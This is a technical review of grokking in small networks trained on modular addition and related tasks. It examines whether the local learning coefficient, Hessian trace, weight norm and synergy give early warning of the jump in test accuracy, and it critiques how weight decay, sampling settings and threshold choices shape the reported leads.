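The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how much room a network's weights have to move before the loss gets noticeably worse. Researchers can estimate it from the training data alone, so any early warning it gave of the jump in test accuracy would not need a test set. But the estimate depends heavily on the method's settings, some of which can shift when the estimate changes during training.

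### The volume of nearly equal weights

Suppose training has brought a network to a minimum of the loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume usually shrinks as a power of it, and the LLC is the exponent:

V(ε) ∝ ε^LLC

Two networks with two weights each can have different LLCs. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights within the tolerance ε fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC is 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 divides the first area by 16 but only halves the second.

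A weight adds 1/2 to the LLC if changing it raises the loss quadratically, and nothing if changing it has no effect. A model with d weights that all matter independently therefore has an LLC of d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower LLC, because many combined changes to their weights leave the outputs the same. The steepness of the basin doesn't affect the LLC, because multiplying the loss by 100 changes the constant in front of the power but not the exponent.

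Singular learning theory connects the LLC to generalisation through the free energy of a region of weights, which is approximately

n × loss + LLC × ln n

where n is the number of training examples. A Bayesian learner, which considers all settings of the weights and favours those that fit the data, prefers regions with low free energy. If a memorising and a generalising solution fit equally well, it prefers the one with the lower LLC. With p = 53 and 40% of the table for training, n is 1,123 and ln n is about 7. An LLC lower by 10 then lowers the free energy by 70, which makes that region about 10³⁰ times more probable.

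A network trained by gradient descent can still spend thousands of steps at the less probable solution. The theory ranks the two solutions but doesn't predict when training will move from one to the other, so the timing has to be measured.

### Estimating the coefficient with noise

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a network with thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead start from a copy of the trained network, let its weights wander nearby and record how far the training loss rises:

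estimated LLC = nβ × (mean loss while wandering − loss at the start)

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampling favors weights with low loss, and Lau and colleagues set it to 1/ln n. With n = 1,123 training pairs, nβ is about 160, so a mean rise in loss of 0.5 gives an LLC of about 80.

Each sampling step moves a copy of the network slightly down the gradient of the training loss, pulls it back towards the starting weights with strength γ, and adds random noise. The pull keeps the copy from drifting into another basin. The original network then continues training, unaffected by the sampling.

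Repeating this throughout training takes a lot of compute. The basin-selection paper, which provides the most detailed LLC curves for grokking, used three chains of 700 sampling steps per estimate and saved a checkpoint every 100 epochs. Estimating the LLC at all 1,000 checkpoints would take 2.1 million sampling steps, more than twice the roughly 900,000 training steps.

### What can distort the dates

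The size of the sampling step limits how far the copy can move. Steps that are too large make the sampler unstable, while the copy hardly moves if they are too small, so the estimated LLC is close to zero. In the basin-selection paper, the noise had a variance of 0.0001 per step, or at most 0.07 over 700 steps. The tether alone would have allowed a variance of 0.2, so in the flattest directions the sampling ended before the copy had spread as far as the tether allowed.

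The tether also makes the estimate depend on steepness, which the exact LLC ignores. If the loss rises by hx²/2 when the weights move a distance x in some direction, and the sampler runs long enough, that direction adds

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate instead of 1/2. The table shows this contribution for γ = 5. The first value of nβ is the one recommended by Lau and colleagues for 1,123 pairs, the second comes from the basin-selection paper, and the third comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which also studied addition modulo 53 with 40% of the table and the same tether.

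| Curvature h | nβ = 160 | nβ = 30 | nβ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

The exact LLC would count 0.5 in every cell. A fall in the estimate can therefore mean that some directions stopped affecting the loss, or only that the basin became less steep. Different settings could also place the fall at different times in the same run, because each gives most weight to a different range of curvatures. The basin-selection paper estimated the LLC of one trained network with several tethers and step sizes, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. It therefore keeps the settings fixed across runs and compares only estimates made in the same way.

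The third problem is that the formula assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss. Early in training the loss is still falling, so the copy can find better weights. If its mean loss is 0.02 lower than at the start, the estimate with nβ = 160 is −3.2, but a volume exponent can't be negative. Weight decay is still moving the weights even during the plateau.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) reduced this problem by preventing the copy from moving along the gradient at its starting point, so that it could not simply follow that gradient to lower loss. Their work, *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, was a hackathon project published as a forum post. They found the resulting curves consistent between runs with the same settings, but warn that estimates away from a minimum are much more sensitive to those settings and cannot be checked against an exact theoretical value.

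### The peak, the fall and the final level

The main experiment in the basin-selection paper averages 100 seeds of a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on addition modulo 53 with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.00001. The networks fitted the training data almost immediately. The estimated LLC rose to a peak during the plateau, fell while validation accuracy climbed, and kept falling after accuracy levelled off.

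Whether the LLC leads or lags the jump therefore depends on which event is timed. The LLC peaks before the jump, falls much of the way during it, and reaches its final level afterward. The timing of effective rank was similarly mixed in Truong's experiments and those of Mehendale and Chopra, because it also depended on the event chosen.

The LLC peak would also give less warning than its timing suggests, because a researcher watching the run could identify it only after the estimate had fallen by more than its noise. By then, accuracy may already be rising.

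Averaging over seeds could also exaggerate the lead, as it did in the earlier example with five seeds. The paper's public records include the losses, accuracies and LLC during each run, so anyone could calculate the lead for each seed and see how much of the averaged lead remains.

The basin-selection paper reports that the LLC closely mirrors the validation loss, and a separate forum post found the same in a similar network. Tracking the loss would by itself give the LLC a lead over test accuracy. On this evidence, the LLC can substitute for the validation loss when no test data are available, but there is little sign that it moves before that loss does.

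The rise before the peak is even harder to interpret. One reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's post pointed out that the test loss began to fall sharply after about the fifth checkpoint, but the only change in the LLC curve there was a steeper rise, which the reader thought could simply reflect the falling training loss. This objection is reasonable because the estimate measures how much noise raises the loss, and noise can raise it more when the network has just fitted its training data.

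### Comparison with curvature

The basin-selection paper also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace adds up the curvature in every direction. The paper estimated it from 100 random directions, a standard method that avoids computing the whole matrix. Like the LLC, the trace peaked before the jump and then fell. After accuracy levelled off, the trace rose while the LLC kept falling.

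The trace can rise while the LLC falls. In a hypothetical model where ten directions each have a curvature of 1, the trace is 10 and the exact LLC is 5. If six of them stop affecting the loss and the other four sharpen to a curvature of 5 each, the trace doubles to 20 while the LLC falls to 2. The paper suggests something similar happens after grokking, as weight decay continues to simplify the network while the directions that still affect the loss become steeper.

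This separation is the best evidence in the paper that the LLC estimate contains information beyond average curvature, but it comes too late to help date the jump. Until the end of the transition, the trace would have given much the same dates.

Part of the earlier agreement may come from the tether. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a direction with curvature well below 1/6 adds about three times its curvature to the estimated LLC. If most directions were that flat, the estimate would be roughly three times the trace, regardless of the exact LLC. Repeating the estimates with a weaker tether and longer sampling would show how much of the agreement remains.

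### Learning rate and weight decay

An appendix to the basin-selection paper repeats the main experiment with other values of p, hidden widths, learning rates and weight decays. The LLC still tracked the emergence of generalisation in each case, so the overall shape doesn't depend on one choice of hyperparameters. The plots don't show whether the peak's lead grows or shrinks with weight decay; determining that would require event times for each run.

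The appendix does measure the size of the delay, using a grokking severity score equal to the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over all epochs. A run with perfect training accuracy that stayed at zero validation accuracy for 30,000 of 100,000 epochs and then jumped to 100% would score 0.3. Severity fell markedly as the learning rate increased, with similar trends at several weight decays. Networks trained at higher learning rates also had lower LLC peaks.

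The basin-selection paper interprets the lower peak as a sign that high learning rates steer training away from complex solutions, but it doesn't derive this link. Lau and colleagues saw a compatible pattern in an image classifier, where higher learning rates gave a lower LLC and better test accuracy. But a higher learning rate also makes weight decay act faster at each step, and in Kim's runs that alone shortened the delay almost proportionally, so the lower peak could be a side effect of faster weight decay.

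Severity is also flawed as a measure of delay because its formula gives a score of zero both to runs that finish below 95% validation accuracy and to runs that generalise with no delay. A low score therefore needs checking against the share of runs that grokked.

### Does memorising have the higher coefficient?

The usual explanation for the fall is that the network moves from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. The basin-selection paper derives a formula for the LLC at each stage in a two-layer network that squares its hidden values. With p = 53 and a width K of 1,024, these formulas give the memorising solution the lower LLC.

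| Stage | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy training (upper bound) | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Feature learning (generic value) | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The lazy formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the second, which has p weights per neuron. The later formula counts both layers, so each neuron contributes 2p input weights and p output weights, minus one because scaling up the input weights and scaling down the output weights can leave the network's answers unchanged. Most of the apparent increase comes from including the first layer.

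A smaller effective width could restore the claimed order. According to the paper, neurons that have died or duplicate others don't add to the later value. If the trained network had at most 343 distinct, active neurons, about a third of the total, the later value would fall below 27,136. In the paper, the final LLC also grew in proportion to the width, which is evidence against a fixed number of effective neurons but consistent with a fixed fraction of the width.

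A fairer comparison would count the same weights on the same data at both stages. With squared error at a smooth minimum, the LLC is half the number of independent weight directions that change the outputs. The number of these directions can't exceed the number of outputs. The training set has 1,123 pairs with 53 outputs each, which limits the LLC to about 29,760. Even the full table of 2,809 pairs would limit it to about 74,440.

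By this count, the generic value of 80,896 can't be the LLC of this network on modular addition, because it is above both limits. The formula assumes that any change in the function the network computes would show up in the data, but 2,809 possible inputs are too few for that.

Kim's smaller network allows this fairer count for a memorising solution. In the middle of the plateau, its 2,686 training outputs imposed 2,686 independent conditions on the weights. If those weights count as a minimum of the loss, their LLC under squared error is 1,343, the highest value the training data allow. The generalising solution's LLC could equal that value but not exceed it. This gives some support to the claim that the memorising solution has the higher LLC, but it doesn't show that the LLC falls, or when.

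Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the LLC directly for networks at the end of training. The networks that generalised had an LLC of about 8p, twice the theoretical minimum for their architecture, and the paper suggests that they may have needed at least two copies of the addition mechanism. To study memorisation, Panickssery and Vaintrob trained the same architecture on 80% of the entries in tables with random answers. For tables with up to 25 numbers, the LLC was close to 0.8p², apart from a constant offset, which is about one unit for each stored entry.

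At p = 23, these fits give a learning coefficient of 184 for a generalising network and 423 for a memorising one. The gap widens with p because the coefficient grows linearly for generalising networks and quadratically for memorising ones. These are different networks trained on different tasks, so the results don't show when the coefficient changes during a run. They support the idea that memorising a large table takes more effective weights than computing its entries.

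The same experiments raise two doubts about what the LLC estimate measures. Networks with p = 53 learned between four and seven frequencies, yet their LLCs were within about 10% of each other, so a network could gain or drop a frequency without a visible change in the LLC. Larger networks also had only slightly higher LLCs, whereas the basin-selection paper found that the LLC grew in proportion to width. The two projects used different architectures and sampling settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

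### Free energy and the length of the delay

If the LLC governed the timing of grokking, its change across the transition might be related to the length of the plateau. Lakkapragada (2025) tested this in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* by training 500 networks on addition modulo 53. In the 168 that grokked, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after grokking and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the delay.

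Lakkapragada proposed that the delay grows exponentially with the drop in free energy. The hypothesis came from the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to an energy barrier. A line fitted to the 168 runs had the expected slope, but its R² was low, so the change in free energy explained little of the variation in delay.

The sign of the result is also ambiguous. The paper defines the change as free energy before grokking minus free energy after, but describes this difference as negative, which would mean free energy rose. If the intended subtraction is after minus before, larger drops went with longer delays, as the hypothesis predicts.

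Even a close relation would be difficult to interpret, because the waiting time in the Arrhenius equation depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on how much lower the second state's energy is. Lakkapragada recognises this and lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work.

Leaving out the 332 runs that didn't grok could also bias the result, because the sample may be missing many of the longest delays. The LLC estimates come from only two points in each run, so they can't show whether the LLC moved before or after accuracy.

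A second test used 60 very small networks whose training loss drops suddenly several times. The fitted slope was positive with one method of detecting the drops and negative with a simpler one. Lakkapragada called the test inconclusive.

The estimator did better on linear networks with a restricted rank, where theory predicts the LLC. Its estimates followed the predicted curve, with fitted coefficients about 13 to 14% too low. On a simple regression task, however, a large network meant to memorise had a lower LLC than a compact model that generalised. The two had different architectures, so this doesn't contradict the usual account of grokking, but it shows that a lower LLC doesn't always mean better generalisation.

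### A simpler measure with the same curve

In the forum post, the LLC tracked test loss, and a commenter asked whether the weight norm would do so just as well. Another reader trained a few networks with almost the same settings, found that the LLC and weight norm curves looked very similar, and concluded that the two measure basically the same thing in this task.

This is informal evidence from a handful of runs, but it seriously challenges the use of the LLC to date grokking. The norm takes far less computation and has no sampling settings to tune. If the LLC follows the same curve as the norm, an early fall in the LLC could come from weight decay alone.

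A reply in the discussion argued that theory gives no general reason for the LLC and the weight norm to agree. In the free energy, the LLC multiplies ln n, while the norm appears only in a term that stays constant as n grows. The reply also cited a transformer trained to solve regression problems from examples in its input, whose LLC fell late in training while its norm rose. The two may therefore agree in grokking only because the task's simpler solution happens to have smaller weights.

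The tether may also explain some of the similarity. In a network with several layers, the effect of changing one layer's weights depends on the size of the weights in the others. Smaller weights therefore tend to make the loss less steep, which lowers the tethered estimate even if the exact LLC stays the same.

Kumar and colleagues trained networks without weight decay that grokked while their weight norm rose. Measuring the LLC in such runs would help to separate these explanations. If the LLC still peaked before the jump and fell during it, shrinking weights could not be the reason. If it rose with the norm instead, the fall in the usual runs would reflect weight decay more than generalisation.

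## Weight norm, weight decay and the length of the lead

The weight norm takes little compute to measure, but its change is harder to time than that of the other four quantities. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step, so the norm often drifts down through the whole plateau without a sudden change. Weight decay also affects how long the plateau lasts. A lead of 1,000 steps at one setting could be 10,000 at another, so comparisons of leads across studies need to correct for differences in weight decay.

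### Why the norm has no natural event time

When the error signal is negligible, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so the norm shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a network trains with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and groks 1,000 steps after it memorises. The table shows when its norm would pass four possible thresholds if weight decay alone changed the weights.

| Share of the norm lost since memorisation | Steps after memorisation | Lead |
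|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 895 |
| 50% | 693 | 307 |
| 75% | 1,386 | −386 |
| 90% | 2,301 | −1,301 |

The same norm curve leads grokking by 895 steps or lags it by 1,301, depending on the threshold. No threshold is more natural than the others, because the norm loses 10% of its current value every 105 steps. Some papers track the squared norm, which falls twice as fast and halves after 346 steps, so the lead at the 50% threshold grows from 307 to 654 steps. Golwala's finding that the norm lags grokking therefore can't be separated from the threshold rule and weight decay used.

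Real norm curves are more complicated than this. The norm may rise while the network fits its training data, then fall, then level off when the loss gradient balances weight decay. The peak is easy to date, but it reflects memorisation more than generalisation. A better candidate is the first clear departure from exponential decay. On a plot of the logarithm of the norm, pure decay is a straight line with a slope of −ηλ per step, so a bend means that something other than weight decay has started to act on the weights.

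### The Omnigrok account

The idea that the weight norm controls grokking goes back to *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues studied how training and test loss depend on the norm. Training loss was low at any norm above a certain value, while test loss was low only within a middle band. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at a norm well above the band. Weight decay then slowly lowers the norm, and the network generalises when the norm reaches the band. Liu and colleagues also produced delayed generalisation on image, text and molecule data by enlarging the starting weights.

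In this account, the natural event time for the norm is the step at which it enters the band. But the edges of the band have to come from other runs, and they are useful only if they stay the same when the training settings change. The account also predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the decay strength, which is easier to test.

### The decay clock

Suppose the norm is R at memorisation and has to fall to r before the network generalises. Pure decay gives r = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ R after t steps. Since ηλ is small, the time needed is approximately

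t = ln(R / r) / (ηλ)

The norm halves in ln 2 / (ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, that is about 693 steps for λ = 1 and about 6,930 for λ = 0.1. Decay time scales with 1/(ηλ), which is 1,000 steps in the first case and 10,000 in the second. In either case, the norm takes about 1.1 times that long to fall to a third of its value.

The delay depends only logarithmically on the norms. Doubling the starting norm adds 0.7 units to the delay, whatever the starting value, while halving the weight decay λ doubles the delay. Differences in weight decay between two studies will therefore usually affect the delay more than differences in starting norm.

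The norm-separation delay law, proposed in 2026, applies this clock to grokking. It states that the plateau lasts about as long as it takes the squared norm to shrink from its value at memorisation to its value in the generalising solution:

grokking time − memorisation time ≈ ln(squared norm at memorisation / final squared norm) / γ

up to a constant factor, where γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, a single-author preprint, describes the law as closely related to its own calculation of how much weight decay a network needs.

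Under the law, γ can exceed ηλ for AdamW, and the supporting runs gave γ = 0.0014 where ηλ was 0.001. Weight decay alone multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)² per step, a decay rate of 0.002. The fitted rate is about 30% slower than that, as it would be if the error signal were counteracting the decay. The law's proponents instead compare γ with ηλ and interpret the difference as AdamW speeding up the decay by 40%.

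### How well the delay law fits

The evidence for the law comes from 293 runs, mostly on one-layer transformers learning modular addition with AdamW. The threshold for both memorisation and grokking was 99% accuracy. One experiment varied λ with η fixed at 0.001 and p at 97, using ten seeds per setting. All 40 runs with λ between 0.1 and 1 grokked. The delays in the table are approximate because they are worked back from the experiment's reported averages. The last column gives, in the same units, the delay that pure decay would produce from the measured norms.

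| λ | Grokking time | Grokking time × ηλ | Delay after memorisation | Delay × ηλ | Predicted delay × ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 1.27 | 12,100 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 1.47 | 4,200 | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 1.58 | 2,100 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 2.10 | 990 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

Over this range, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). Increasing weight decay tenfold made the delay about twelve times shorter, and the product of the delay and ηλ stayed between 0.99 and 1.26. The grokking time fits this relationship less well because it includes the memorisation time, which doesn't shrink as λ grows.

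In this experiment, the law succeeds because of its 1/(ηλ) factor, and the norms do not improve its predictions. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the predicted value rises slightly while the measured value falls, so dividing by the logarithm of the norm ratio makes the delays less consistent.

The same runs are evidence against a single critical norm. At λ = 0.1, the squared norm of the generalising networks was about 1,940, while at λ = 1 the networks were still memorising at about 2,650 and ended near 270. At λ = 2, they memorised at about 600, well below the norm at which the λ = 0.1 networks generalised, yet only three of ten grokked. The norm at which a network generalises depends on its weight decay, so a range of norms measured at one setting can't be used to determine when the jump happens at another.

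Changing the learning rate gave a much worse fit. With λ = 1, the mean grokking time was 840 steps at η = 0.002 and about 100,000 steps at η = 0.0001, so a 20-fold drop in the learning rate made grokking take nearly 120 times as long. The norms could explain the extra factor of six only if the logarithm of their ratio were six times larger, which would require, for example, a ratio of a million instead of 10. A straight line fitted to grokking time against 1/η has an R² of 0.92 but gives negative times at the two highest learning rates, so a high R² is weak support for proportionality. Kim varied both settings in a smaller network, trained with momentum instead of AdamW, and found that the grokking time was almost exactly proportional to 1/(ηλ). The choice of optimiser may account for the difference.

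Varying the modulus also tests how the delay depends on the norms, since λ and η stay fixed. Over 49 runs with seven primes, the correlation between predicted and measured delay was 0.91, but the prediction underestimated the drop in delay at larger primes. Between p = 53 and p = 127, the predicted delay fell from about 1,680 to 1,000 steps, while the measured delay fell from about 2,090 to 590.

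### Multiplication and sparse parity

The law's proponents also trained 20 networks on modular multiplication. All 20 grokked, and in each one an exponential curve fitted the fall in the squared norm with an R² above 0.988. This R² doesn't measure how well the law predicted the delay.

The measured delays were much longer than the law implies. For p = 53, the squared norm fell from about 10,430 to 257 at a fitted rate of 0.0018, which gives a delay of about 2,060 steps, but the networks took 4,280. For p = 97, the formula gives about 2,050 steps and the networks took 3,320. The law holds only up to a constant factor, so a twofold discrepancy doesn't refute it, but the constant would have to differ between tasks. With p = 97, multiplication took three and a half times as long as addition, which needed only 950 steps, although the logarithm of its norm ratio was only 1.2 times as large.

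On sparse parity, a version of the parity task in which only three bits of the string affect the answer, the law predicts no delay, and none appeared. In 15 runs with a small fully connected network, training and test accuracy rose together, or test accuracy rose slightly earlier. The squared norm at the end was 1.6 to 2 times its value at memorisation, so there was no large memorising solution for weight decay to shrink. This result fits the law but is weak evidence for it, because many other theories of grokking would also predict no delay when a network finds the general rule immediately.

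### Where the law should fail

The derivation assumes that the training gradient is zero once the network has memorised the training data, so that only weight decay and some noise move the weights. This can't hold for the whole plateau, because with no gradient the weights would shrink to nothing and the network would forget that data. The gradient has to return at some point, and the weight changes it then causes could include building the generalising circuit, which also takes time. The law doesn't model that construction, apart from a term for how quickly the test loss reflects the new solution.

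It also assumes that the network can memorise. With plain gradient descent at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the network failed to memorise in every run, because the decay overwhelmed the error signal from the start and the norm fell almost to zero.

According to the law, a delay under weight decay occurs only if the norm is larger at memorisation than afterwards. Truong's networks grokked late with their norms held fixed, so something other than a falling norm can cause a delay. The law does not cover the networks of Kumar and colleagues that grokked without weight decay while their norms rose, because its formula gives an infinite delay when λ is zero.

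The law is also less useful as a forecast than it looks, because it requires the final norm, which is unknown at memorisation. The runs behind it stopped soon after they grokked, so the "final" norm was measured close to the jump. If a norm shrinks exponentially, the time between any two readings is the logarithm of their ratio divided by the rate, so some of the agreement between law and data would appear for any event in the run. Predicted and measured delays were almost uncorrelated among ten seeds trained with identical settings, where differences in settings or task could not create a correlation. This is a weak test, though, because the measured delays were recorded only to the nearest 200 steps and nine of the ten predictions lay within 165 steps of one another.

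### Three intervals to scale separately

The delay law concerns the whole plateau, from memorisation to the jump. An internal measure divides a run differently, into three intervals that may not depend on weight decay in the same way:

- the wait, from memorisation to the event;
- the lead, from the event to the jump in test accuracy;
- the settling time, from the jump until the measure reaches its final value.

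If an interval follows the decay clock, multiplying it by ηλ gives the same number at every setting. The invented example below compares two measures in networks that grok one clock unit after memorising, with η = 0.001. Measure A moves 300 steps after memorisation whatever the weight decay, while measure B moves 0.6 clock units after memorisation.

| Interval | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | Interval × ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
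| Wait for A | 300 | 300 | 0.30, then 0.03 |
| Lead of A | 700 | 9,700 | 0.70, then 0.97 |
| Wait for B | 600 | 6,000 | 0.60 at both |
| Lead of B | 400 | 4,000 | 0.40 at both |

The lead of A grows even faster than the lead of B, but only because the jump comes later. Weight decay has no effect on when A moves, though researchers who report only the lead could conclude that it does. The wait distinguishes the two cases, since its scaled value falls tenfold for A and stays the same for B.

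To run this test on real networks, a researcher would train several seeds at each of four or more values of λ, keep the thresholds the same throughout, and plot each interval multiplied by ηλ against λ. A flat line means the interval scales with the weight-decay timescale, 1/(ηλ). A line that rises in proportion to λ means the interval lasts a fixed number of steps. A line between these suggests a mixture, such as a fixed time to build the generalising solution followed by slow removal of the memorising one.

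The next step is to change η and λ while keeping their product fixed. If the clock alone determines the intervals, they shouldn't change. The learning-rate results above suggest that they often would with AdamW.

The logging interval should shrink as weight decay (λ) increases, because the delay before grokking gets shorter. Logging every 100 steps is fine when the lead is 4,000 steps, but at λ = 2 the entire plateau may last only a few hundred. When weight decay is weakest, many runs won't grok before training stops, and the analysis has to include these censored runs. Dropping them would remove the longest delays and make the delay seem to depend less on weight decay than it does.

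### What the published sweeps show

Most sweeps of weight decay report the grokking time or the share of runs that grok, not the lead of a measure. Sivasankar came closest to a sweep of the lead by training copies of one synchronised network with three weight decays. The remaining time to grokking was inversely proportional to λ, so it followed the decay clock, within the resolution of checkpoints 500 steps apart. But the experiment used only one network, and the stronger decay began only after synchronisation, so it doesn't show how weight decay affects the wait before synchronisation.

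For rank, Truong varied the norm budget instead of λ and found that the settling time depended on it much less than the grokking time did. Mehendale and Chopra varied weight decay in their MLPs, but reported only how it affected the size of the late fall in rank, not when the fall happened. If the plateau's length scales with the weight-decay timescale but the settling time doesn't, the lag of rank will look much larger relative to a short plateau than to a long one, even if the network compresses in the same way.

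Theory predicts when the kernel should change, but there are no data to test the prediction. Lyu and colleagues proved that lazy training ends at a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), so the time before the kernel changes should scale the same way. Kumar and colleagues showed that weight decay shortens the grokking delay in a transformer, but they did not determine when the kernel changed at each setting. The basin-selection paper plots the learning coefficient at several weight decays but does not give event times.

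None of these studies reports a lead for each run over a range of weight decays. Until one does, it is reasonable to convert published leads to clock units before comparing them, but the conversion rests on an assumption and would mislead for any measure that behaves like A in the invented example.

### The critical weight decay

The clock is also relevant to how much weight decay a network needs to grok at all. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* trained transformers with four layers and eight attention heads on addition modulo 97, and fitted a curve to the share of runs that grokked at each value of λ. The critical value is the λ at which the fitted transition occurs. The preprint repeated the test on a plain MLP and on two architectures that read their input one item at a time and carry a memory forward, the LSTM and the newer Mamba.

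| Network | Critical λ | 95% confidence interval | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.0144 | 0.0106 to 0.0159 | 46 of 70 |
| Transformer | 0.0158 | 0.0109 to 0.0200 | 140 of 210 |
| LSTM | 0.0365 | 0.0299 to 0.0473 | 22 of 70 |
| MLP | 0.0511 | 0.0495 to 0.0591 | 13 of 70 |

A weight decay of λ = 0.05 is therefore more than enough for Mamba, where all ten runs grokked at λ = 0.02 and above, but barely enough for the MLP, where only three of ten grokked at λ = 0.05. Comparing leads between architectures at the same λ can mean comparing all of one network's runs with only the fastest runs of another. The networks also differ in size, and the LSTM had about nine times as many weights as the small transformer, so architecture alone may not explain the differences in the table.

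These values may depend largely on how long training lasted. The small transformers took about 1,090 epochs to grok at λ = 0.1. If that time grows as 1/λ, it reaches 10,000 epochs at λ = 0.011, which is close to the critical value in the table. The runs on the three other architectures all stopped at 10,000 epochs, so a network with weight decay below the critical value might still grok if training continued. Doubling the length of training would settle this, because the critical value would halve if it came from the 10,000-epoch limit and would otherwise stay the same.

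The preprint's own calculation supports this. It assumes that the norm must complete 99% of its fall before training ends, and derives a critical λ that is inversely proportional to the length of training. With 20,000 epochs this gives 0.0124, which is inside the measured interval. Assuming 95% instead gives 0.0081, which is outside it. The preprint uses 99% to match its accuracy threshold, but 99% of the fall in norm need not correspond to 99% accuracy.

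That calculation includes a factor of 18.6 by which AdamW supposedly speeds up the decay of the norm. Most of this factor appears to come from counting time in epochs. With about 4,700 training pairs in batches of 512, an epoch contains nine or ten steps, so the per-step factor is about 2. In four other seeds, the per-step factor ranged from roughly 0.8 to 2. The estimate of the critical λ is unaffected because the length of training is also measured in epochs, but using 18.6 to convert a lead into clock units would give a result that is off by a factor of about ten.

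As weight decay λ rose from 0.1 to 2, the grokking time in these transformers fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs. This is a 13-fold drop for a 20-fold increase in λ, a little less than the clock predicts. At λ = 10, the attention heads all became identical and the networks did not grok.

### When weight decay changes the number of events

Scaling a lead assumes that the same event happens at every weight decay. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, found a case where it doesn't. They measured synergy, the information that a group of neurons carries jointly but that no smaller part of the group carries. For example, if an answer depends on whether two neurons agree, neither neuron alone reveals anything about it, but together they determine it. The opposite is redundancy, where several neurons carry the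 same information.

Clauw and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using five seeds. They sorted the neurons into ten clusters of similar behaviour, then searched every combination of clusters for the most synergistic and the most redundant. With λ = 0.1, synergy rose, fell, and rose again before it declined as test accuracy climbed. With λ = 2, it rose once, to a higher peak, and then immediately declined.

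The lead would be long at λ = 0.1 and short at λ = 2 if measured from the first peak in synergy, but the difference would be much smaller if measured from the last peak. Neither result would be wrong, but a plot of the lead against λ would mix a change in speed with a change in the sequence of events. The curves need to be checked for extra peaks before the peak times are used in a scaling plot.

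The paper describes λ = 0.1 as low, though one passage gives the value as 0.01. But its learning rate was 0.03, so ηλ was 0.003 even with λ = 0.1. Under weight decay alone, the norm would halve in about 230 steps, three times as fast as in the standard setting with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. With λ = 2 it would halve in 11 steps. The two-peak pattern therefore occurred under fairly fast decay, and it may not appear in the transformers of Nanda and colleagues.

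Clauw and colleagues also adapted a set-up from *Omnigrok*, training a network without weight decay, with starting weights eight times their usual size and the norm held constant. This network also grokked after a rise in synergy. Its norm had no event time under any rule, so synergy can change before the jump without being driven by a fall in the norm. Clauw and colleagues rescaled their curves and judged the phases by eye, so their results give the order of events but not the leads in steps.

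### Growing norms and late collapse

The weight norm does not always fall before the jump in grokking. Prakash and Martin (2026) report a network that grokked without weight decay while its norm was growing. Much later in training, it lost its ability to generalise, which they call anti-grokking. In such a run, a rule based on a fall in the norm would never give a date, and a rule based on any large change in the norm would give a date unrelated to weight decay.

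The preprint *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* reports a similar collapse with weight decay on. Of its 20 transformers, each trained for 20,000 epochs, 16 kept generalising to the end: all five at λ = 0.1, four of five at λ = 0.5, three of five at λ = 1 and four of five at λ = 2. Collapse seems rarer at the weakest setting, but only one or two runs collapsed at each of the others, too few to establish a trend. In the run reported in most detail, at λ = 1, test accuracy ended at 46%.

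Prakash and Martin track the collapse with an exponent computed from the spectrum of the weight matrices. The exponent falls when a few directions become much stronger than the rest. In the transformer run that ended at 46%, it dropped from 2.07 to 1.39 by epoch 500, around the time of the accuracy jump, and stayed low for the rest of training, so it did not indicate when the collapse would happen.

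Late collapse makes the settling time harder to define. If a measure keeps changing after the jump, its "final" value may belong to a network that no longer generalises, and any event time based on a share of the total change will shift too. The runs behind the delay law showed no such changes in the 5,000 steps checked after grokking. But the transformers that collapsed had trained for up to 20,000 epochs, or over 180,000 steps, so a 5,000-step check would probably have missed their collapse. A researcher who wants to know how far a measure has moved by the jump should compare its value at the jump with its later value while test accuracy is still high, and report separately what happens if accuracy then falls.

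## Testing whether an early signal predicts anything

A lead shows only that a measure moved before test accuracy did. Several papers go further and present a measure as an early warning of grokking, or as part of its cause. These claims need more evidence than a lead:

- To predict whether a network will grok, a signal must raise an alarm in networks that grok and stay below its threshold in networks that never do.
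- To predict when, it must forecast the grokking time more accurately than the average grokking time of earlier runs does. The test needs new seeds that played no part in choosing the alarm rule.
- To show that the signal is part of the cause, an experimenter must alter it, keep everything else the same, and find that the grokking time changes.

The average grokking time is a hard baseline to beat because grokking times often vary little between seeds. Someone who has already trained a few networks with the same settings can predict fairly well when the next one will grok without looking inside it.

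### A lead in every seed

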